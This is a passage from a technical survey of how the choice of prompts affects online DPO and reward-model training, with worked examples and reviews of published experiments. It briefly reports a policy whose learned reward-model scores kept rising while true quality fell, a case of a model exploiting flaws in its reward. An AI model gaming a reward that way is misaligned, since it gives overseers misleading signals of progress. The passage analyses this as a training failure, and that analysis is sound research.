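where $\psi(x,y)$ is a list of numerical features of the prompt and response, and the single vector $\theta$ says how much each feature counts. If the features include "a long answer to a request for an explanation" and "a long answer to a request for a fact", the policy can learn a different length for each type. If the only feature is "a long answer", it has to choose one length for both.

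Suppose it has only that one feature. It then gives a long answer with the same probability $p$ on both types. If a share $w$ of the prompts is type A, the average reward is $wp-(1-w)p=(2w-1)p$, and the objective becomes

$$J(p)=(2w-1)\,p-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p\,\|\,\tfrac12\big),\qquad\text{with its maximum at}\quad \log\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{2w-1}{\beta}.$$

The best policy now depends on the share $w$. If 90% of the training prompts are type A, the log-odds of a long answer are $0.8/0.5=1.6$, so the policy writes long answers 83% of the time. If only 30% of users' requests are type A, the best log-odds for those users are $-0.4/0.5=-0.8$, so the policy should write long answers 31% of the time.

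| Policy | Long answers, type A | Long answers, type B | Average reward when 30% of prompts are type A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 50% | $-0.20$ |
| One parameter, trained on 90% type A | 83% | 83% | $-0.33$ |
| One parameter, trained on 30% type A | 31% | 31% | $-0.12$ |
| Separate parameters, trained on any mixture of both | 88% | 12% | $+0.18$ |

Training on the wrong mixture of prompts leaves users with a worse model than the starting one. The developer might not notice, because the average reward on the generation prompts rises from 0.40 to 0.67.

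Matching the mixture of prompts helps, but much less than being able to tell the two types apart. With one parameter, the right proportions only produce the best compromise between people who want explanations and people who want facts, whereas a model with separate parameters doesn't need to compromise. If the proportions matter a great deal, the model may be failing to distinguish requests that it should.

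These figures come from maximising the shared objective directly. Minimising the DPO loss gives nearly the same policies if the judge chooses at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities. With 90% type A prompts, the long answer wins about 68% of comparisons with the short one, and the policy writes long answers 83% of the time. With 30% type A, it writes them 32% of the time. The proportions matter even more if the judge always picks the better answer. The long answer then wins 90% of comparisons with the first mixture and 30% with the second, and the policies write long answers 99% and 16% of the time. A more decisive judge doesn't protect the policy from the wrong mixture, because each verdict is correct for the prompt being judged.

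Modern language models can tell a request for an explanation from a request for a fact, so the one-parameter policy is an extreme case. General habits are more likely to carry over between prompts, such as how long to write, how warmly, or how readily to refuse. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found something similar with unfamiliar responses. DPO's implicit reward had little length bias on the dataset's answers but correlated strongly with length on answers from the trained policy. The proportions of prompts matter only to the extent that habits carry over between them, which has to be measured in a large model.

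### When the judge doesn't know the prompts

The example has assumed that the labels are right. Recall that if a judge is right with probability $a$, DPO fits an implicit reward gap of $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$. Suppose the judge is right 75% of the time on the kind of prompt it learned from, 55% on a less familiar kind and 45% on a kind it has never seen. With an even reference policy, the policy ends up as follows:

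| Judge picks the better answer | Fitted reward gap | Policy gives the better answer, $\beta=0.5$ | Policy gives the better answer, $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.10 | 90% | over 99.99% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 60% | 88% |
| 45% | $-0.20$ | 40% | 12% |

At $\beta=0.1$, a fall in label accuracy from 55% to 45% turns a policy that usually gives the better answer into one that usually gives the worse one. When $\beta$ is low, even a slight preference in the labels can change the policy a lot, whether or not the preference is right. If the developer had left these prompts out of training and the policy had separate parameters for them, it would still give the better answer half the time. Judging more answers to the unfamiliar prompts would only make the policy favor the worse answer more reliably.

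A judge that is right only 45% of the time over many comparisons must be making systematic errors, like an outdated reward model. It might favour long answers to requests for quick facts. The calculation also treats all comparisons of one kind as equally difficult, but an average of 55% could come from a judge that is almost always right about some prompts and almost always wrong about others. The policy would then thoroughly learn the wrong answers to the second group.

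A reward model can acquire this kind of bias in the same way as the one-parameter policy. Suppose it has only one number for length and learns from comparisons in which 90% of the prompts are type A. It learns to score the long answer 0.78 points higher for both types. If it then labels responses for a policy that has separate parameters for each type, and that trains on exactly the prompts users will send, the policy will write long answers to 83% of type B prompts, though the best figure is 12%. The error comes from the labels, since the prompts match, the responses are fresh, and the policy could easily have learned the right length for each type. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes a related point about responses, that a reward model fitted to the starting model's answers can prevent PPO from reaching the best policy even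 with unlimited data.

The judge has to be reliable on the generation prompts, but its training data needs to match their proportions only if the judge is too simple to treat different kinds of prompt differently. A reward model with separate parameters for types A and B, trained on enough comparisons of each, would label both correctly whatever mixture the policy trained on.

There is evidence that reward models lose accuracy on unfamiliar prompts, although LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, found them more sensitive to unfamiliar responses. A high score on a public benchmark doesn't rule the problem out. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) notes that these benchmarks cover many tasks but don't control what the reward models trained on, so a model may score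 well because it has already seen similar prompts. The same caution applies when a prompted language model is the judge. Guo and colleagues measured their judge's agreement with people only on the three tasks they trained on, and those figures may not hold for other kinds of request.

Matching the prompts does not guarantee good labels either. When Sun, Zhang and colleagues replaced their true judge with a reward model learned from the preference data, online training barely improved on the starting model, even on test prompts from the same collection. The reward model's scores kept rising while the true scores fell. Because the prompts were familiar, the more likely cause is unfamiliar responses.

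### Prompts missing from training

A prompt type that never comes up in training has $\mu(x)=0$, so its term drops out of the objective. The objective then has the same value whatever the policy does on that type. The argument that proportions don't matter therefore holds only if $\mu(x)$ is positive, however small.

The result then depends on whether the two types of prompt share parameters. If they have separate parameters and the developer trains only on type A, the policy learns to give long answers to 88% of type A prompts and stays at 50% on type B. For users who send 30% type A, the average reward rises from $-0.20$ to $-0.09$. With one shared parameter, the policy gives long answers to 88% of prompts of both types, and the average reward falls from $-0.20$ to $-0.35$. Leaving prompts out of training is therefore harmful only if training on the others makes the policy's answers to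 the missing prompts worse.

A policy can also generalize correctly to prompts it wasn't trained on. One that learns to answer anxious speakers calmly may do the same for anxious exam candidates without seeing one in training. A general assistant depends on this, because users will always send requests that aren't in the training data. The training data therefore only needs to include prompts close enough to the target prompts for the same lesson to hold, but the objective doesn't define how close that is.

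Some authors think DPO is especially weak here. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO does poorly on prompts unlike its training data because it lacks a separate reward model, which could learn general preferences and apply them to new prompts. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* gives a similar reason, that DPO's implicit reward may not generalise to a new type of prompt. These objections apply most directly to offline DPO, because online DPO usually has a separate judge that can label the policy's answers to new prompts. But the judge can teach the policy only about prompts that appear in training, since users' later requests go to the policy alone. PPO's reward model has the same limitation.

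### A penalty measured on the wrong prompts

The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy close to the reference, but it may not limit the damage on missing prompts because it is averaged only over the generation prompts. In Mandal and colleagues' formulation, as in the usual one, the reward and the penalty both depend on the same prompt distribution, so a policy can move far from the reference on other prompts without increasing the penalty.

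Suppose the reference policy already handles quick facts well and gives long answers to only 1% of type B prompts, while still splitting type A evenly between long and short answers. Let $\beta=0.1$, and let one shared parameter multiply the odds of a long answer by the same factor on both types. Training on type A alone multiplies the odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Long answers rise to almost 100% on type A, with a KL divergence of 0.69, and from 1% to 99.6% on type B, with a divergence of 4.56. The objective includes only the divergence on type A, so a developer who monitors divergence on the generation prompts will see nothing unusual.

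This failure has a cheap partial remedy. Calculating the penalty requires responses from the policy and probabilities from the two models, but no judge. The developer could add an equal number of type B prompts to training and apply the penalty to them without any reward. The best setting of the shared parameter would then give long answers to 95% of type A prompts and 15% of type B. The policy would give up a little on type A and keep most of what it could already do on type B. (Song and colleagues' HyPO already applies a KL penalty to unlabelled responses.)

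DPO on its own has no explicit penalty to extend in this way, and its reference policy restrains it only on prompts that supply pairs. Extending the penalty also works only when the reference policy answers the extra prompts well. If the reference policy handled type B badly, the penalty would help preserve its bad answers.

### Whether the fine-tuning prompts need to match

The quality of the reference policy depends partly on the prompts used in supervised fine-tuning, so the rule could also mean that generation prompts should resemble them.

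A mismatch in prompts can matter because coverage may be poor on kinds of request that were rare in fine-tuning, and fresh sampling improves it only slowly. A poor reference policy also makes the optimal policy worse. If a good answer is worth one point more than a bad one and $\beta=0.5$, the optimal policy gives the good answer 88% of the time when the reference policy gives it half the time, but only 7% of the time when the reference policy gives it 1% of the time. Perfect labels and any number of fresh pairs would not raise the 7%, because the penalty for moving further from the reference policy outweighs the extra reward.

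The remedy is a better reference policy or a smaller $\beta$. At $\beta=0.1$, the same 1% becomes 99.6%. Restricting the generation prompts to those the model already handles well would also avoid the problem, but it would leave out the requests where the model most needs to improve. The fine-tuning and preference prompts don't need to overlap. Sun, Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept theirs separate, although they took both from the same collection.

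### Which distributions need to agree

The strict rule is too demanding in some cases and too lenient in others. Generation prompts need to cover the kinds of request in the target distribution, because the policy otherwise has to generalize to them from other prompts. The proportions matter to the extent that habits learned on one kind of request carry over to others. Developers can rarely measure this in advance, so roughly matching the proportions of users' requests is a sensible default. Reweighting prompts can have the same effect as changing how often they appear.

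Judge prompts have to prepare the judge for the generation prompts. They do not also need to match the target prompts, because the judge only labels responses to generation prompts. If a team's reward model was trained on cooking questions and its users will ask about tax, generating pairs from cooking questions keeps the labels reliable but teaches the policy little about tax. Using tax questions instead makes the training relevant, but the labels may be wrong.

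In such a case, no choice of generation prompts can match both the judge and the users. The developer can have people label a sample of answers to tax questions and see how often the judge agrees with them. If the judge is right clearly more than half the time, the new prompts are probably worth using, with a $\beta$ large enough to allow for its errors. Otherwise, the developer needs better labels first, and until then may do better to leave tax questions out or apply only the KL penalty to them. Overall accuracy across both subjects could hide the problem, because a judge that is right on 80% of the cooking questions and 45% of the tax questions averages 62.5% if the two are equally common.

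This conflict disappears when a checker can compare answers with a correct key. The checker works as well on geometry as on algebra because it needs no training on similar problems. The developer can therefore choose generation prompts to suit the users, regardless of what the judge was trained on. Sun, Zhang and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of online training when a strong reward model or such a checker is available. With only a set of human preferences, they consider offline methods competitive, because online training then depends on how good a reward model one can learn.

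The checker doesn't bring the generation prompts closer to the target prompts, and it can widen the gap because it limits generation to prompts with a known answer. Even if its labels are right on every prompt, the model can still learn a shared habit in the wrong proportions, as it did with the judge that always picked the better answer.

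## What experiments on prompts have found

The examples so far used invented numbers, and only real training runs can show how much the choice of prompts matters in a large model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports the most directly relevant experiment, which used PPO on models that are now several generations old. It tested several sets of generation prompts with each of several judges, so the results show how the choice of prompts interacts with the choice of judge.

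Their policy was Tulu 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. They trained four reward models, using two sizes (13 and 70 billion parameters) and two datasets. The first was UltraFeedback, with about 61,000 pairs. The second was a mixture of six datasets with about 260,000 pairs, some of them on mathematics. They tested the finished policies on 11 benchmarks of factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction-following.

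### Prompts aimed at one skill

Ivison and colleagues first tried to improve a single skill, solving the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark. The starting model got 46% of them right. They compared three sets of generation prompts, nominally 20,000 in each: problems from GSM8K's training set, mathematics questions from several collections of user requests, and a random sample of UltraFeedback's prompts. They found the mathematics questions by having a larger Tulu 2 model tag each request by subject.

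With the GSM problems as prompts, both 70B reward models raised accuracy considerably, and the best policy reached 62%. With the 13B reward model trained on UltraFeedback, policies trained on either set of mathematics prompts did worse than those trained on UltraFeedback's own prompts, although the mathematics prompts were closer to the benchmark. Ivison and colleagues concluded that targeted prompts help when the reward model is strong, and that a weaker one does poorly with prompts unlike those it was trained on.

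The targeted prompts account for less of the improvement than the rise from 46% to 62% suggests. When the 70B UltraFeedback reward model scored answers to the full set of about 61,000 UltraFeedback prompts, the policy reached 58%. General prompts could therefore produce 12 of the 16 points. The GSM set also had fewer distinct problems than its nominal size of 20,000. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a later family of open models, counts only 7,473 problems in GSM's training set, so a set of 20,000 would have to repeat them.

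Another of Ivison and colleagues' tests suggests that the 13B reward model could judge unfamiliar problems fairly well. The starting model wrote 16 answers to each GSM question, and a reward model picked one. Accuracy rose from 46% to 60.5% with the 13B UltraFeedback reward model and to 67% with the 70B one. If the 13B model had been unable to rank these answers, accuracy would have stayed near 46%. It probably became unreliable only as PPO changed the answers, so response shift may have contributed as much as prompt shift to the poor result.

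The 70B UltraFeedback reward model did well on the GSM problems but poorly on the other mathematics questions. Ivison and colleagues suggest that those questions were outside the reward model's domain, but UltraFeedback isn't a collection of school word problems either, and some of the other questions came from UltraFeedback itself. The other questions may have been harder to judge, or too unlike GSM to improve the score. The two sets differed in difficulty, format and source, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

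### Adding prompts to a general mixture

Ivison and colleagues tested whether adding mathematics and coding prompts could improve a general assistant in those areas without making it worse elsewhere. They added 20,000 prompts of each kind to UltraFeedback's, then randomly cut the pool back to its original size of 60,908, so roughly 40% of the prompts were new. The table gives the results with the original prompts first and the mixed prompts second.

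| Reward model | GSM accuracy | Coding score | Average over all benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 53.0 → 54.5 | 47.7 → 47.8 | 62.2 → 61.9 |
| 13B, mixture | 51.0 → 50.5 | 46.8 → 43.8 | 61.6 → 60.9 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 58.0 → 56.5 | 47.3 → 48.4 | 62.8 → 62.4 |
| 70B, mixture | 51.5 → 52.0 | 46.1 → 44.9 | 61.8 → 61.1 |

The overall average fell with all four reward models, by at most 0.7 points. Scores for mathematics and code, the two skills the new prompts were meant to improve, each rose with two reward models and fell with the other two. Ivison and colleagues think that UltraFeedback was already varied enough, so adding more mathematics and code mainly came at the expense of other tasks. They also tried keeping the whole enlarged pool, so that the new prompts didn't replace any others, and saw no further improvement.

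The mixed prompts lowered scores far more with a newer policy. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and the 70B UltraFeedback reward model, the average was 65.8 with the original prompts and 58.9 with the mixed ones, below the starting model's 61.3. The reasoning score fell from 60.8 to 40.6. A drop that large in a single run could mean that training went wrong for some other reason, so it isn't good evidence of what the prompts do. Still, the small losses with Tulu 2 may not be typical.

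*Tulu 3* reports a similar result for offline DPO. It tests three sets of synthetic prompts as additions to its preference data, one each for mathematics, coding and following precise instructions. The mathematics and coding sets did not improve their target benchmarks and slightly lowered the average score. The instruction-following set raised both its target score and the average.

That success may have little to do with the prompts, because the developers built the instruction-following pairs differently. They started with a request that contained explicit constraints and had GPT-4o loosen one of them. They then used the answer to the loosened request as the rejected response to the original. For example, if a user asks for a reply in under 50 words, the rejected response might be a good answer that runs to 80. Unlike mathematics pairs labelled by a general-purpose judge, these pairs are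 almost certain to be labelled correctly, and the label reflects one specific mistake.

Ivison and colleagues also ran offline DPO on parts of UltraFeedback, which draws its prompts from six sources. Each source produced the best score in at least one category, which they took as a reason to use varied prompts. The sources ranged from 811 to almost 21,000 prompts, which must account for some of the differences in overall average, so sources of similar size are easier to compare. About 10,000 prompts from Evol-Instruct gave an average of 58.1, and about the same number from UltraChat gave 58.6. Two sources with around 20,000 prompts each gave 57.9 and 58.9. The full dataset gave 61.0.

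One of the six sources was TruthfulQA, which was also the benchmark for truthfulness, so its prompts matched the target as closely as possible. Yet training on them left the truthfulness score at 55.7, slightly below the starting model's 56.6. Prompts from Flan V2, a collection of tasks for instruction tuning, raised the score to 62.4. The comparison isn't fair, because the TruthfulQA set had only 811 prompts and the Flan set had about 26 times as many. But it does show that a close match can't make up for having very few prompts.

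### From PPO to online DPO

Ivison and colleagues varied the generation prompts only with PPO, because they had found it better than offline DPO overall. Their broad finding was that a judge's quality limits which prompts are useful. This should also hold for online DPO, which relies on its judge in the same way.

The size of the effects is less likely to carry over, because the two methods use the judge's scores differently. Suppose a reward model scores every answer to tax questions three points too high. In online DPO the error cancels, because both answers in a pair respond to the same question. In Ivison and colleagues' version of PPO, the policy wrote one answer per prompt, so the value model had to learn to predict high scores on tax questions before PPO could distinguish good answers from answers that scored well only because of the error. Online DPO should therefore be less affected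 by this kind of error.

Online DPO should be the weaker method when the reward model can barely separate two answers, because its labels don't record how far apart the scores are. When scores on unfamiliar prompts are mostly noise, online DPO will train on many near-random labels. A developer can avoid some of this by discarding pairs with close scores, as 01.AI did in the offline stage of Yi-Lightning. We can't tell from either argument which method would be hurt more by the mixed prompts in Ivison and colleagues' experiment.

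### Real and synthetic prompts with the same judge

In all these experiments, the judge could be wrong more often on one set of prompts than on another. Sun, Zhang and colleagues removed this possibility by treating their judge's scores as the truth. They had one fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model answer two sets of prompts, real requests from the LMSYS-1M collection and synthetic requests written by a language model, and labelled the answers with Nemotron-4-340B-RM, a large reward model from NVIDIA. They then ran offline DPO on each set and used the same reward model to compare the trained models with the starting model. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals over three runs.

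| Training prompts | Win rate, LMSYS test prompts | Win rate, AlpacaEval | Average reward, LMSYS test prompts | Average reward, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50% | 50% | 5.284 | 5.383 |
| Real (LMSYS) | 70.5 ± 1.2% | 71.6 ± 2.0% | 5.503 ± 0.016 | 5.600 ± 0.006 |
| Synthetic | 67.3 ± 1.0% | 73.3 ± 1.1% | 5.487 ± 0.008 | 5.635 ± 0.015 |

Training on real requests worked slightly better for new requests from the same collection, where training on synthetic prompts produced 93% as much improvement in average reward. On AlpacaEval, whose prompts came from neither set, the synthetic prompts did slightly better. The intervals for the two AlpacaEval win rates overlap, but those for the average rewards don't. A developer whose users' requests resembled neither set would have had no reason to prefer the real requests.

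Sun, Zhang and colleagues also scored the models on MT-Bench, a public chat benchmark, but the scores fluctuated too much to show which set was better. Noise like this can easily hide a three-point effect on win rate.

The experiment treats Nemotron's scores as the truth, so by definition the judge was equally reliable on real and synthetic requests. The experiment doesn't test how often Nemotron agrees with people on real requests, or whether it agrees as often on synthetic ones. If Nemotron overrates some answers to synthetic requests, an evaluation based on its own scores can't reveal it.

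The design isolates the effect on the policy fairly well. The same model wrote all the answers and the same judge labelled them, so neither the source of the responses nor errors in the labels can explain the gap. But other differences between the prompts might explain it, since the synthetic requests could be easier, harder or more varied than the real ones. The starting model had also learned to follow instructions from other LMSYS requests, so the real prompts matched both its fine-tuning data and the test.

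The judge made a much larger difference than the prompts. In the paper's online training, replacing Nemotron as the judge with a learned reward model lowered the 8B policy's win rate on the LMSYS test prompts from 78.6% to 57.3%. That drop was about seven times as large as the drop from replacing real prompts with synthetic ones.

### New prompts and reused ones

*Tulu 3* tested whether developers can reuse fine-tuning prompts to generate preference pairs. It compared 100,000 prompts that the model had seen in fine-tuning with 100,000 unseen prompts from the same sources, generating and labelling the responses in the same way. With offline DPO, the new prompts gave a slightly higher average score.

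Both sets of prompts came from the same sources, so they should have been about equally difficult and varied. This makes the comparison cleaner than most. It measures whether a prompt becomes less useful once the model has learned a good answer to it. It doesn't measure prompt shift in the usual sense, because the two sets had roughly the same distribution.

A second comparison in the same report gave a conflicting result. The developers added prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations between real users and a chatbot, to a larger mixture. Adding only WildChat prompts already used in fine-tuning gave a better average score than adding those and new ones together. In the final recipes, the 70-billion-parameter model trained on almost 83,000 WildChat prompts that fine-tuning had not used, while the 8-billion-parameter model trained on none of them.

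These differences are small. Averages in the report's mixing experiments ranged from about 60.5 to 62.3, and repeating the fine-tuning of the 8B model with different random seeds moved its average by up to 0.3. Reusing fine-tuning prompts seems to do little harm, and the best mixtures contained both reused and new prompts.

The number of distinct prompts seems to matter more. Performance rose when the developers added pairs with new prompts, but not when they made more pairs from the same prompts. UltraFeedback has four responses to each of about 64,000 prompts. The developers expanded the dataset to 180,000 and then 383,000 pairs by pairing these responses in different ways. The model trained on the largest version scored about the same on average as the one trained on the smallest, and slightly worse on GSM and AlpacaEval.

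The largest dataset contained almost every pairing of the existing responses, since four responses form six possible pairs and six times 64,000 is about 384,000. The policy saw each response more often, paired with different ones. Online DPO may still gain from returning to a prompt, because the policy has changed by then and writes responses that no earlier pair contained. Pan and colleagues' theory and Kim and colleagues' experiments both suggest that the policy can learn more from new responses than from further comparisons of old ones.

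### How reward models cope with unfamiliar prompts

Testing the judge alone, on prompts and responses it hasn't seen, measures its errors more directly than training a policy, where other factors also affect the result. LeVine and colleagues tested a small public reward model this way, one trained on English summaries. They translated the texts to be summarised, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, and checked how often the model still picked the summary that people had preferred.

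The last column uses the earlier calculation to convert these accuracies into the share of better answers a policy would learn to give under DPO. It assumes $\beta=0.5$, an even reference policy, and a judge that is equally accurate on every pair.

| Text to summarise | Summaries | Accuracy | Better answers after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 87% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 85% |
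| English | Translated | 65.7% | 79% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 77% |

Unfamiliar responses reduced accuracy more than three times as much as unfamiliar prompts did. Translation separates the two effects more cleanly than the methods in the other studies, because it can change the prompt or the response and leave the other as it was. It also keeps the meaning, so the summary that people preferred in English should still be the better one.

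In a second test, LeVine and colleagues randomly inserted, deleted and replaced words in the prompts. The reward model's accuracy fell less than they expected, even when the prompt had become nonsense. They took this to mean that reward models are relatively insensitive to unfamiliar prompts. A more worrying possibility is that this reward model hardly used the prompt, since one can often tell a clear summary from a muddled one without reading the original.

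A judge that ignores the prompt will look robust to prompt changes as long as the same response remains the better one. It will fail when the right choice depends on the prompt, as with the long answers that suited explanations but not quick facts, and translating the prompts would not reveal this failure. The two-point drop is therefore best read as the effect of changing the language. Changing the subject may cause a much larger drop.

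LeVine and colleagues also looked for a way to warn developers that a reward model is on unfamiliar ground. They combined the two rewards in a pair into a single number, which is higher when both rewards are low:

$$S(x,y_1,y_2)=-\log\big(e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}\big).$$

When only the responses were in another language, this score ranked an unfamiliar example above a familiar one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. When only the prompts were in another language, it did so 63% of the time. The weak result for prompts isn't surprising, because the zero point of a reward model's scores can differ from one prompt to the next. A low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the prompt is unfamiliar.

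Changing the subject of the prompts can be much more damaging. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compares ordinary reward models with the implicit rewards of models trained by DPO. In its results for RewardMATH, a mathematics dataset, both kinds chose correctly more than 97% of the time on familiar data. In a different domain, both fell to between 51% and 57%, close to guessing. When only the wording changed, the ordinary reward model scored 92% and the implicit one 52%.

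A shift in domain necessarily changes the responses as well as the prompts, because an answer to a request for advice looks nothing like a solution to an equation. Only artificial cases such as translation can separate the two changes completely. A measure of their combined effect may be more useful to a developer, since generating pairs from a new kind of prompt always produces a new kind of response.

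A policy that labels its own pairs often uses its implicit reward, which can be less accurate on unfamiliar data than a separately trained reward model. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* compares the two after training both on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. The implicit reward was less accurate on summaries of news articles, even though the same people had labelled both datasets. Over a wider set of tests on unfamiliar data, it trailed by 3% on average and 7% at most, although the two did equally well on familiar data.

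The 2025 paper's results partly conflict with this, as implicit rewards did as well as ordinary reward models or better when the domain changed. By its account, implicit rewards depend too much on exact wording. News summaries differ from Reddit summaries in both subject and style, so the earlier result may partly reflect the change in style. An ordinary reward model still looks like the safer choice for judging responses to unfamiliar prompts, because it does better when the wording changes and usually not much worse when the subject changes.

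### Unfamiliar prompts in iterative DPO

The Apple study also includes the experiment closest to online DPO with unfamiliar prompts. The researchers trained both judges on UltraFeedback, then ran two rounds of iterative DPO on a different set of prompts, with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model as the policy. The Gemma model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 5.9% initially and 10.1% after offline DPO on UltraFeedback. The two iterative rounds raised it to 13.9% with the ordinary reward model and to 11.1% with the implicit reward.

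Labels on prompts from outside the judge's training data were therefore good enough to improve the policy, and the better judge improved it more. There was no matching run on UltraFeedback's prompts, so it is unclear how much the unfamiliar prompts hurt the results, or whether they helped by adding variety. The policy's responses were also changing, so the gap between the two judges reflects both the shift in prompts and the shift in responses.

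Measuring that drawback would require a crossed design. A team could train one reward model on cooking questions and another on tax questions, run online DPO on each subject with each reward model, and have people evaluate all four policies on both subjects. Comparing policies trained with the same reward model would show the effect of the generation prompts, and comparing policies trained on the same prompts would show the effect of the reward model's training. The team would also have to match the two subjects for difficulty, for instance by choosing questions that the starting model answers well equally often. Ivison and colleagues came closest to this design, but their reward models differed in size or in the amount and quality of their data, never in subject alone.

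## Choosing prompts during training

Few developers can run a crossed experiment for every project, but online DPO needs prompts throughout training. A developer can reuse existing prompts, save some for later rounds, have a model write new ones, or pick the most useful from a large pool. Each choice affects the mixture of requests the policy learns from, often without anyone deciding what that mixture should be.

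### Reused prompts and new batches

The simplest source of prompts is the preference dataset. The developer discards the old answers and has the current policy answer the same prompts, as Guo and colleagues did. These prompts usually suit the judge, which was often trained on the same data, but they may not resemble what users ask. They also become less useful as the policy gets better at answering them, because fewer of its pairs contain one answer that is better than the other.

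Alternatively, the developer can hold prompts back so that every round uses ones the policy hasn't trained on. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) published an open recipe of this kind for iterative DPO in *RLHF Workflow*. They took 60,000 prompts from six public collections and used a new 20,000 in each of three rounds. For each prompt, they sampled several answers from the current policy, half at temperature 1.0 and half at 0.7, and paired the answers that a reward model scored highest and lowest.

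Their 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model had a length-adjusted win rate of 10.2% on AlpacaEval 2 after supervised fine-tuning. Offline DPO raised it to 22.5%, and the three rounds of iterative DPO raised it to 31.3%. These results don't separate the benefit of new prompts from that of fresh answers, but the comparison of new and reused prompts in *Tulu 3* suggests that the new prompts contributed only a small part of the gain.

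Holding prompts back changes when the policy trains on them, but not the mix of requests. Dong and colleagues assume that all their prompts come from one fixed distribution, so if 90% of the prompts in the pool are requests for explanations, about 90% of each batch will be too. Several of the six collections also supplied training data for the reward model. The recipe therefore keeps the generation prompts similar to the reward model's training prompts, but does nothing to ensure that they resemble users' requests.

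Never reusing a prompt also requires a very large pool. At a batch size of 128, 60,000 prompts last about 470 updates, less than a quarter of the number it took for Guo and colleagues to see a change in behaviour.

### Prompts written by a model

A language model can write as many prompts as a developer wants. Yuan and colleagues, whose policy judged its own answers, used a separate Llama 2-Chat model with fixed weights to write prompts. For each new prompt, they showed this model eight examples, six from human-written data and two that a model had written. They then filtered out prompts that were too similar to existing ones, contained certain keywords or had an unsuitable length. The remaining prompts led to 3,964 preference pairs for the first round of DPO and 6,942 for the second.

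New prompts can have the same gaps as the examples. The human-written examples came from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations that contains relatively few reasoning tasks. Over the two rounds of DPO, the policy's score on MT-Bench rose by 0.34 points out of ten for mathematics, code and reasoning, compared with 0.55 points for the other categories. Yuan and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the examples, but that may be only part of the reason, since a policy weak at mathematics is probably also a poor judge of mathematical answers.

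Over the same two rounds, accuracy fell from 57.5% to 53.1% on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, and from 35.5% to 31.9% on the factual questions in Natural Questions. Yuan and colleagues suggest that prompts modelled on Open Assistant may not exercise the skills these benchmarks need, and they propose starting from more varied examples.

The mixture can also narrow from round to round if a model learns from examples that it wrote itself. Suppose 60% of the human-written prompts ask for explanations and 40% for quick facts. The model imitates the mixture in its examples, but sampling at a temperature below 1 increases the share of the more common type. Sampling at 0.6, the temperature Yuan and colleagues used, raises the odds of one option over another to the power $1/0.6$. If a single choice determined the type of prompt, 66% of the first batch would ask for explanations.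 If each later batch took its examples only from the batch before it, the share would rise to 76% in the second batch and 87% in the third.

Real prompts contain many tokens, so the effect may not be this regular. But the example shows why it helps to keep using human-written data. If six of every eight examples come from the original mixture, the share of explanations settles at about 70% instead of continuing to rise. Filtering out prompts with similar wording is less effective, because it removes near-copies but allows any number of differently worded requests for explanations.

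Yuan and colleagues plotted the prompts and answers from their first batch alongside the human-written ones and found good overlap. The proportions could still differ, and later batches could drift. They also report that the newly trained policy can write the prompts in each round. Changes in the policy would then affect both the questions and the answers, so a habit of asking about familiar subjects could reinforce itself. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* leaves this feedback out of its basic set-up. It calls the training loop "entirely self-contained" because the policy supplies its own rewards, but the prompts still come from a given distribution $\mu$.

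A model can also rewrite prompts to make them more useful for training. *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (2024) introduces a method called eva, which treats training as a game between a creator that evolves the prompts and a policy that learns to answer them better. The creator might turn the panicking user's message into one from someone with only ten minutes to prepare a presentation in a second language. It can use any existing technique for rewriting prompts, and it can work while the policy trains. The paper reports significant gains from creating prompts as well as reordering existing ones.

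As the policy learns to answer its original prompts well, they produce fewer useful comparisons. Evolving the prompts counteracts this, but it also deliberately moves the generation prompts away from the original pool, which may take them further from both the judge prompts and the target prompts. A prompt that is informative for the policy isn't necessarily one that users would send. A prompt may also look informative only because the judge scores the answers erratically.

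### Selecting the most informative prompts

With a large enough pool, a developer can choose prompts instead of writing them. Active selection uses the current policy to estimate which prompts or pairs would be most useful for training it. Three recent methods do this in different ways, with conflicting results.

Oh and colleagues tested a method that begins by choosing the prompts whose answers the policy is least certain about. For each prompt, it samples $M$ answers and calculates

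$$H(x)\approx-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\pi_\theta(y^{(m)}\mid x),$$

which is high when the policy gives its own answers low probabilities. Among the chosen prompts, it then selects the pairs with the largest gap between their implicit rewards. The control runs chose pairs at random and used the same number of labels.

DOTA, from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, is meant to avoid generating answers to prompts that it won't use. The policy answers a random 3% of the prompts, and a small model learns from these answers which prompts are likely to produce similar pairs. DOTA then groups all the prompts into clusters, 125 of them for one dataset. It samples a few prompts from a cluster, has the policy answer them and a reward model label the answers, and gives each pair the score

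$$\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x).$$

A high score means that the policy is more likely to write the answer that the judge rejected. DOTA goes on sampling from the clusters with high average scores, but adds a bonus for those it has seldom tried. The bonus for cluster $j$ is

$$\frac{K}{1+N}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{T_j+1}},$$

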